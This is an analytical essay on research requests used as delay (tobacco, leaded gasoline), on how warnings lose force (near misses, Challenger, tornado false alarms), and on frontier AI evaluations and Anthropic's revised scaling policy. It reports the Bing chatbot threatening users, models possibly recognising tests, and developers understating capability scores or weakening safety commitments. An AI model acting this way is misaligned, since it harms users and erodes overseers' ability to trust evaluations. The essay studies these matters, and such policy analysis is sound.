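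In the tobacco industry's most famous document, an internal Brown & Williamson proposal from that year, the author wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* explains that the document concerned advertisements with text defending cigarettes. It is good evidence of a plan to create controversy, but a later memo reveals more about research. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, sent the memo to the institute's president in May 1972, eight years after the Surgeon General's report. He wrote that the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" for nearly 20 years. As SourceWatch quotes the memo, one part of the strategy was to encourage research as "the only way to resolve the question of health hazard".

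The tobacco companies did pay for research, and they argued in court that they had kept their promise to do so. But lawyers helped choose the projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) traced their role through leaked company papers and documents from Congress. A lawyer preparing for lawsuits has little reason to fund the study most likely to reveal harm, though a scientist trying to settle the question would want that study first. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry used similar strategies from the 1970s to influence research on second-hand smoke.

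People outside the industry also preferred research to action. The National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its work on a less hazardous cigarette, assuming that the companies wanted to sell one. *Blowing Smoke*, by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, extends the accusation to universities, foundations and health organisations, which it portrays as addicted to money for endless research. The account is polemical, but scientists and charities do have their own reasons to want research funds, so a preference for further study is weak evidence of industry influence.

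The companies' aim is well documented, but its effect is harder to measure because they also lobbied Congress directly and because, after 1964, political pressure probably mattered more than any real uncertainty. In a 1998 legal settlement, the companies agreed to dissolve three of their research and lobbying bodies. Kessler later barred them from re-creating these bodies in any form, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts. In her 2006 ruling, she made more than 4,000 findings of fact and called the evidence of an illegal scheme "overwhelming", according to *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016).

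### Leaded gasoline from 1922 to 1996

Both sides of the leaded gasoline dispute asked for research at different times, and officials once refused it because it would take too long. In October 1922, a chemist warned the Public Health Service that the fuel was a serious menace to health, and an Assistant Surgeon General proposed experiments. Rosner and Markowitz report that the head of the responsible division objected that the experiments might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. The fuel went on sale the following February.

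General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924, the company had gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later, the newly formed Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed. A General Motors research director had meanwhile assured the American Medical Association that the unfinished study would find no danger. The Bureau published its reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth victim of the New Jersey accident died.

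Critics of the fuel responded by demanding another study. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, wanted a public body "beyond suspicion" to conduct it, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson also called for an unbiased investigation. Neither was trying to help the industry. Their request was also met under favourable conditions, because the manufacturer had suspended sales in May 1925 and had good reason to want a quick answer. Once sales resumed in 1926, it had little to gain from further independent research.

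In the Surgeon General's committee report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) expected states to revise their regulations based on the findings of follow-up research. But their recommendation gave neither a date for this research nor a level of lead absorption at which states should act.

It would be unfair to judge the committee by what doctors learned later. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* notes that many of the men examined in 1925 had spotted blood cells, which doctors did not yet recognize as a warning sign, and that doctors had no test for lead in the blood. The later decision to leave the research to the industry is much harder to defend, because the committee had asked for government supervision and public money.

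Independent evidence eventually came from a geochemist, Clair Patterson, who documented how industry and leaded gasoline had increased the amount of lead in the environment and in people. The EPA commissioned a review from the National Research Council, which reported in 1972. Several of the panel's members and advisers had ties to the oil and lead industries. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the EPA therefore did not base its health assessment on the review, while the lead industry cited it as reassurance.

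The EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in 1973, and an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, but the United States did not ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes a similar delay in New Zealand, which also finished its phase-out in 1996, eight years after the main local research on lead and children's health was published. Better evidence did not end the use of leaded fuel promptly there, so a lack of evidence cannot have been the only obstacle.

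### The case for rules that produce evidence

In 2024, several politicians and researchers argued that governments should not adopt demanding rules on AI without strong evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied with an argument that has four steps:

1. The evidence about AI risks is biased, because of who produces it and what is easy to measure.
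2. A government that demands strong evidence before acting will therefore neglect some risks systematically.
3. Some rules produce evidence and impose only a small burden.
4. Governments should pass those rules first, and a lack of evidence is a reason to do so.

Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. One study found that many tests of whether AI is harmless mostly measure its general ability. Technology companies produce a large share of AI research, and most computer science academics have at some point worked for them or received their money.

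Studies with different funding can reach very different conclusions. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*, an article by public health advocates, cites a review of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. In that review, 95.1 per cent of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7 per cent of studies funded by the tobacco industry. The gap alone cannot show which group was right, because the studies may have asked different questions. Past funding for an academic's department is also a much weaker tie than funding for a particular study.

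The second step follows only if the bias tends to hide danger. Casper and colleagues give good reasons to expect this for slow social harms and unprecedented disasters. Other biases exaggerate danger. Developers can attract investors by overstating what their models can do, and researchers who campaign for regulation may publicise the most alarming of many tests. In one comparison by OpenAI, all six models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use.

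The third step depends on a distinction between rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on certain models, and rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is the second. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for employees who reveal violations. They consider the harm from registering a model unnecessarily practically negligible. This is plausible for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take skilled people and time. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work.

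These measures would also change companies' incentives to learn about risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A duty to document risks would remove the advantage of staying silent, much as a testing requirement would have done for American chemical companies.

Rules that require developers to produce evidence are weakest after the evidence arrives. Under the European chemicals law, for example, files have accumulated faster than regulators read them. In comments on a draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, warned of "transparency-washing", in which token disclosures demand little of developers and hold nobody to account. A summary that rates a model's risk as "medium" does not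 let outsiders check the method. Legislators might also treat a reporting law as if it had dealt with the danger, and the law would then become a way to delay.

### What the tobacco and oil cases can show about AI

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess whether several unattributed statements came from debates on AI, tobacco or climate change. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another is from a 2024 letter opposing California's AI bill. The statements sound alike, but someone who was right to ask for evidence would have used much the same words, so the resemblance is little help in judging who is right on AI.

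The same problem affects the choice of cases. Tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all proved to be real dangers. If companies call for more research in nine disputes out of ten, whether or not the danger is real, such a call should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. To learn more, researchers would have to include disputes in which the doubters were right, such as the swine flu scare of 1976.

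Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco and oil more narrowly, to show what can happen when companies know more about a risk than the public does. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. A Stanford engineer later told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In 1980, six months after that briefing, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. An analysis of Exxon's projections found that 63 to 83 per cent accurately predicted later warming, although the company publicly called such projections speculative.

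From these cases, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require companies to disclose risks and let independent experts check the disclosures. They say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. AI companies have published warnings about their own products, which is some evidence of a difference. OpenAI, for example, reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Disclosure is still uneven. In a 2024 index of transparency, developers scored on average 31 per cent for information about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for information about their models' effects on society.

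A conflict of interest is also a poor guide to what someone will recommend. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. The article called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt demanding AI rules. The criticism is fair, since readers needed that information. Yet one of the five, Fei-Fei Li, went on to co-lead the California report, which recommended many of the same evidence-producing measures as Casper and colleagues.

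### How to tell a useful request from a delay

Since motives are hard to observe, it is more practical to look at the terms of the request. A request for more research is more likely to be sincere if the person who makes it:

- names in advance a result that would change his or her mind, and a date by which to expect it
- proposes a study with enough statistical power to detect the danger
- lets the researchers publish without the approval of anyone with a stake in the result
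- accepts a cheap temporary safeguard while the study runs
- keeps to the same standard of evidence when the results arrive or the audience changes.

A promise to accept evidence means little unless it specifies what that evidence would be. In 1954, a vice-president of Philip Morris said the company would stop business the next day if it knew that its products harmed consumers, but he did not say what would count as knowing. According to a University of California, San Francisco comment (UCSF, 2011) on the historian Allan Brandt's work, industry publicists steered even the people who write official health reports towards ever higher standards of proof.

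For decades, tobacco companies told smokers that whether smoking was harmful was still an open question. Once the companies were being sued, they told courts that everyone had always known smoking was bad, so smokers had only themselves to blame, according to the historian Robert Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

These signs can mislead, because an honest official may lack the money for a large study and a clever opponent of regulation could meet most of the conditions. But a small study that has no deadline or agreed consequence, and that its sponsor can suppress, will probably contribute little even if the person who ordered it meant well.

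Governor Newsom's 2024 request for an analysis of frontier AI meets this standard fairly well. The academics he named reported within about nine months, but he had not said which findings would lead him to sign a law. The same standard can apply to advocates of regulation. Those who want to keep new AI models off the market until developers prove them safe should say what evidence would persuade them to allow a release, and opponents who want proof of danger first should say what would persuade them to accept a restriction.

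## How people and institutions get used to warnings

Warnings can lose their effect even when nobody is trying to delay a decision. Suppose engineers find a crack in a dam and warn the town below, but the dam holds. This could weaken the response to the next warning in several ways:

- The dam nearly burst and only a dry week saved it, but residents conclude that it is sound. They have mistaken a near miss, a disaster that chance prevented, for proof of safety.
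- The crack was harmless, and residents trust the engineers less next time. This is the "cry wolf" effect of a false alarm.
- The engineers report cracks every year, and nobody requires the owner to repair them. Officials may believe every report and still treat it as routine paperwork.

People often confuse these effects because in each case someone gave a warning and no flood came, but the remedies differ. Residents who misread a near miss need to learn how close the dam came to bursting, while better instruments would reduce false alarms. Neither remedy would help much if officials believe the reports but have no duty to respond.

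### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager in a story about a mission. In some versions the mission succeeded, in some it failed, and in others only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

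In another experiment, which the two researchers and a colleague later described in the *Harvard Business Review*, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 per cent likely and would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels if they drove on. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

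Some of that confidence could be reasonable, because surviving a storm is evidence that the rover can withstand storms. If someone initially thought the failure rate per storm was equally likely to be 40 or 10 per cent, three safe storms should reduce the probability they give the higher rate from 50 to about 23 per cent. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who were given near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

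Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release about a 2011 study by the same group, reports that both risk experts and members of the public bought less flood insurance after a near miss in an experiment. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

However, some near misses make people more careful. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a later experiment on hurricanes, in which people took fewer precautions after reading about a near miss that did no damage, but not after reading about one with obvious bad consequences. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains that people can see the same event as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened, and that the second view encourages precautions.

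Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, but de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) studied a real one in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. They interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida as the hurricane approached in 2019, and questioned 255 of them again several months after it had missed the state. These respondents said they worried less about flooding than during the threat. This is weak evidence of complacency, because anyone would worry less once a hurricane had gone, and less worry does not always mean fewer precautions.

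### How NASA came to accept damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, and engineers had found them eroded after earlier flights. NASA came to accept this damage, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalisation of deviance".

According to Vaughan, in *System Effects*, each decision to launch the shuttle made sense to the people who made it. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When the damage was unusually bad, they attributed it to circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became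 a Case Study* adds that engineers warned about the cold before the last launch but lacked the data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. In effect, those who wanted to stop had to prove that flying was unsafe.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the O-rings were not a threat. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a loss rate of up to about one in eight. If the true rate had been one in 50, NASA would have had a 62 per cent chance of completing all 24 flights safely. The eroded seals were direct evidence about the weak point and deserved more weight than the number of safe landings.

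Vaughan notes that NASA always halted shuttle flights to correct a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. It kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, partly because meeting the launch schedule helped to secure money from Congress. The formal safety reviews before each launch suffered from a common-mode failure. The reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so a wrong assumption by the engineers passed through every later review.

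After the disaster, NASA kept better records of faults and included engineers in more reviews. But its safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager doubted that foam was the cause and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

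Vaughan's account explains two disasters, but it cannot show how often engineers accept a fault and turn out to be right. A study of faults during two decades of uncrewed NASA flights, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), helps a little. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's commitment to safety was weak, and reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals. This suggests that managers can partly reverse the habit of accepting faults.

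### False alarms

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio. A ratio of 75 per cent is not a good reason to ignore a warning. A family that always shelters will make about three unnecessary trips to the basement for each necessary one.

The strongest evidence that false alarms increase deaths is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other influences on casualties. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. They did not observe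 whether people took shelter, so something else about these areas could explain part of the difference.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done during a recent tornado warning. In counties where the false alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone took protective action were about 18 per cent lower. Yet people had little idea of the actual ratio. Almost 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, and these ratings did not predict whether they took protective action. It is therefore unclear how false alarms could have changed their behaviour, and the researchers urged considerable caution about the result.

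*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average false alarm ratio in these counties was about 88 per cent, and around 30 per cent of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Because few counties had reliable warnings for comparison, the surveys could have missed a moderate effect of false alarms.

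Evidence from other hazards is also mixed. Dillon describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation only slightly affected their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. By contrast, a resident of Carnation, Washington, which has a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, calls the existence of a cry-wolf effect "still debatable".

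Even if false alarms reduce trust, issuing fewer warnings may not help. Lim and colleagues cite 2015 research in which missed tornadoes also reduced trust in the National Weather Service. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

### Public attention

People can also lose interest in a danger without losing trust in those who warn about it. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using American concern about the environment as his main example. It has five stages:

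1. A problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. They realise how much a solution would cost, and that some people benefit from the existing arrangement.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened by the problem or simply get bored.
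5. The issue receives only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes created earlier often survive.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle if they harmed only a minority and were not exciting enough to hold attention. A student guide to the theory (Simonpoli, 2023) applies it to Europe's 2015 migrant crisis and the murder of George Floyd. Such examples show that attention can fade while a problem continues, but not how often this happens.

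Downs left it unclear whether governments act before or after the public notices the cost. The timing matters because a law passed while interest is high can protect people long after they have stopped thinking about the danger. But if officials are still waiting for studies when interest fades, they may face little pressure to act on the results.

Later evidence supports part of Downs's theory. The United States has tended to create and reorganise federal agencies in waves, at different times in different fields. But concern about the environment, which weakened in the 1970s as Downs had expected, grew strongly during the 1980s. A decline in interest is therefore weak evidence that the public will never support action.

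### Leicht's argument about AI evaluations

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, applies similar concerns to tests of AI models. His argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators publish alarming results about a new model. Dramatic findings attract the press, and developers can benefit from them because a dangerous ability is also evidence of a powerful product.
2. The developer releases the model anyway. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release, and evaluators rarely recommended whether to release it.
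3. No visible harm follows.
4. When evaluators give a later warning, opponents of regulation point to the earlier release and argue that nobody needs to listen.

He concludes that evaluations without consequences make later evaluations less influential, so running more of them under these conditions could make matters worse. His example is OpenAI's o1. If it caused no substantial damage, sceptics could say in response to later warnings that evaluators had worried about o1 too.

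The second premise is not always true. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A harmless release might then mean that the safeguards worked, and counting the warning as a false alarm would be a mistake.

The inference from the third premise to the fourth is partly reasonable. Suppose the evaluators are equally likely to be reliable, in which case a warning from them means a 10 per cent chance of serious harm, or alarmist, in which case the real chance is 1 per cent. Each release that proves harmless after a warning makes it somewhat less likely that they are reliable. But if the warnings concern a rarer harm, with a 2 per cent chance if the evaluators are reliable and 0.2 per cent if they are alarmist, the same number of harmless releases is much weaker evidence that they are alarmist.

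| Releases without serious harm | Probability that evaluators are reliable, if their warnings mean a 10% chance of harm | The same, if their warnings mean a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 48% |
| 10 | 28% | 45% |
| 20 | 13% | 41% |

Dismissing evaluators after ten uneventful releases is therefore an overreaction if they warned of unlikely catastrophes. The table is also based on the assumptions that each release is a separate trial and that any harm would be visible soon. If criminals need a year to learn how to misuse a model, several releases could appear harmless before anyone knew the outcome of the first.

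People may disagree about whether evaluators gave a warning at all. Leicht observes that many results show a model doing something dangerous under particular conditions. People who already worried about the model see proof of a dangerous ability, while sceptics reply that the testers asked for the behaviour. A milder version of this disagreement occurs with tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues found that some people considered a warning justified even if no tornado came, while others thought the forecasters had been wrong to issue it.

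No experiment described here tested whether legislators discount AI warnings after harmless releases. The near-miss experiments make it plausible that officials and experts would do so, since NASA staff and professional risk analysts reacted much like everyone else. The research on false alarms gives weaker support, because even frequent false tornado warnings have had no consistent effect on behaviour.

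### Public concern about AI

American adults' concern about AI rose between 2021 and 2025 as evaluations became more common, which suggests that repeated warnings had not made the public indifferent. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025.

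Evaluators probably did not cause the increase in concern. It came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before Britain founded its AI testing institute in November 2023. Over the next two years, evaluators tested many more models while concern hardly changed. This is evidence against a general loss of concern, but the repeated warnings may still have had a smaller effect by keeping concern from rising further as more people used AI.

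In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Respondents may have been thinking about privacy, fraud or jobs, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would react to a test showing that a model could help someone make a virus.

These surveys weaken the claim that the public has got used to warnings, but not Leicht's claim about institutions. NASA knew about the O-ring damage and kept launching. Voters can likewise stay worried about AI while developers and officials treat alarming results as a normal part of a release.

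### Recommendations and track records

Leicht thinks evaluators lose credibility if they publish frightening results and then accept the release without objection, whether or not current models are seriously dangerous. If the results show that they are, Leicht argues, releasing them is a scandal, and evaluators should demand that developers stop. If the results show only where the technology is heading, as Leicht believes, the releases are acceptable but the dramatic language is overblown.

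An evaluator can reasonably take a position between these two. They may think that a model has a 3 per cent chance of enabling a disaster, which could justify stronger safeguards or a month's delay but not a permanent halt. The result may also be inconclusive, so the evaluator cannot tell which description is correct. Still, the dilemma exposes a problem with reports that sound alarming but leave readers to guess what anyone should do.

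As a remedy, Leicht proposes that each set of evaluations end in a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits, and state whether the results concern the present model or progress toward future ones. Since a recommendation involves judgements about acceptable risk as well as test results, he suggests a separate body could make it. Clear recommendations would let outsiders check whether anyone had really "cried wolf" about a particular model.

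A recommendation to release a model could create the opposite problem, because a developer could advertise the recommendation as proof of safety, as Madoff did with the SEC's examinations of his firm. The recommendation would therefore need to name the dangers evaluators tested for and the date by which they should test again.

The accuracy of evaluators' warnings would also be harder to check than that of tornado warnings. Forecasters usually learn within hours whether a tornado came, whatever residents did. If a developer withholds a model on an evaluator's advice, nobody may ever confirm that the advice was good. Warnings that developers ignored without visible harm would still be recorded as apparent mistakes. Evaluators could reduce this bias by also making predictions that others can check without a disaster, such as whether independent testers will reproduce a dangerous ability within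 six months.

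## Frontier AI evaluations and what followed from them

Outside evaluators have published warnings about AI models since 2023. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, counts the actions developers and governments took in response. Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued for rules that produce evidence, wrote it with three co-authors.

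### What outside findings led to

The researchers worked as follows:

1. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that they could track. Each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.
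3. They judged 179 of the 211 to be significant, using criteria they had set beforehand.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154, or 86 per cent. They also found documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

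A response counted only if the company publicly described it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A developer that quietly repaired a weakness, or announced a new safeguard without naming the evaluators who prompted it, was counted as having done nothing. Nobody knows how often this happened, and the true response rate depends heavily on it.

| Share of the 154 findings that companies acted on without documenting it | Share of all 179 findings with a response |
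|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 57% |
| Three-quarters | 78% |

Casper and his co-authors therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently. Outsiders still cannot rely on a repair that nobody has confirmed. A company may have a good reason to stay silent, since describing a repair can help attackers get around it, but it could announce that it had fixed a problem without explaining how.

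The count may also miss adverse findings that never reached the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, warns that an exit clause in their agreement would let the developer stop publication. The public would then learn only that a review had taken place. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without needing their approval, although the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

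Secrecy affects the figure for binding action less, because governments normally publish their laws and orders. But the figure does not mean that governments should have acted 211 times. Many weaknesses should be fixed by the developer rather than through a law, and legislators can respond to a body of research without citing any one result.

The findings counted here were adverse, although some may have left doubt about how much harm would follow. Unclear test results can therefore be only part of the reason so few of these findings had a documented effect.

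### How developers read their own tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and found that developers had run 68 per cent of them themselves. Developers had also funded some of the outside organisations that helped to evaluate their models.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published about their models in the first half of 2025. The companies gave test results and concluded that most of the models were not too dangerous, but they rarely explained how the results supported that conclusion.

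OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI judged that the model was close to the company's danger threshold but had not crossed it, and did not specify what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic thought that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not, but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant. Either a safe or a dangerous model could score as high as o3 did, so the companies were treating inconclusive results as reassuring.

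Some scores also understated what the models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, but METR had scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the two results for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

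On Google DeepMind's only test of this kind, the model scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task, and about 0.72 when the company later allowed several. Extra attempts can easily make this much difference, because a model with a 15 per cent chance of success at each attempt will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73 per cent of the time.

Stein-Perlman admits to picking the clearest examples of low scores, and a poor argument for safety does not mean that a model was dangerous. Anthropic has since published much fuller arguments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out numbered claims about why its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

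### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. It consisted largely of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

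Anthropic also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and competitors. When a model reached one, the company would strengthen its own safeguards and use the evidence to urge them to do the same. The first half of this plan worked in May 2025, when Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The new measures included classifiers, separate AI programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

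The second half of the plan largely failed. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" on biological weapons. They passed most of the tests the company could run quickly. These results kept it from arguing convincingly that the risk was low, but did not establish that the risk was high.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent probability that a new model could give dangerous help. Every dangerous model would pass a quick test, but so would 80 per cent of harmless ones. A model that fails is therefore harmless, but a pass raises the probability of danger only to 24 per cent. Such a test is useful while models still fail it, but almost useless once they pass.

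Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months after adding the safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

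The company and the governments it hoped to persuade applied different burdens of proof. Suppose the company adds safeguards unless the probability of danger is below 5 per cent, while legislators act only if it is above 50 per cent. At 24 per cent, the company adds safeguards and the legislators wait, although both accept the same estimate. Fewer models would fall between the two thresholds if tests were better or if legislators were willing to act at a lower probability.

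In this case an inconclusive result led the developer to act and, by Anthropic's account, weakened the argument for everyone else to act. Anthropic is well placed to know how its evidence was received, but this account suits the company because it places much of the blame for the plan's failure on the state of the science.

### The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Crossing the next thresholds would have been far more burdensome. They covered models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky reported that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development or doing something almost as drastic.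 The research institute RAND had judged the highest level on its own security scale to be "currently not possible".

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines would therefore have badly damaged the company and, Karnofsky thought, done little visible good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wished the pressure did not exist.

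Test results would normally determine whether a company acts, but in Karnofsky's account the burden of acting could have influenced how the company read its tests. European bank supervisors may have faced a similar temptation in 2010, when they had no common fund to cover a large shortfall. Karnofsky had a reason to emphasise the pressure, because it supported his case for changing the policy. His statement that no unreasonable decisions resulted is harder to check, because outsiders did not see the discussions and Anthropic was one of the companies that Stein-Perlman had criticised for unexplained thresholds.

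On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. It also requires the company to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

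Anthropic attributed the change to the ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could easily meet alone. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the original design. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known.

Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe. Suppose three developers each contribute 4 units of risk, or 12 in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8. The argument holds only if the pause raises the combined risk from the other two by more than 4 units, perhaps because a careless company takes the lead. This is possible, but Anthropic has not measured it, and the effect could differ between a pause of a month and one of several years.

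Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the rewrite. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny if it had broken the promise, and a pause would have been a credible sign that the danger was serious. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also complained that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

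Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's new policy more favourably after studying it closely. The company had not weakened any safeguard already in place, and the old policy had let it lower its standards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. Some other critics lost trust in the company because it had let people believe the promise was firm.

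Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now radio programme, July 2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The timing is consistent with that fear, but commercial pressure could have led the companies to do the same without Anthropic's example.

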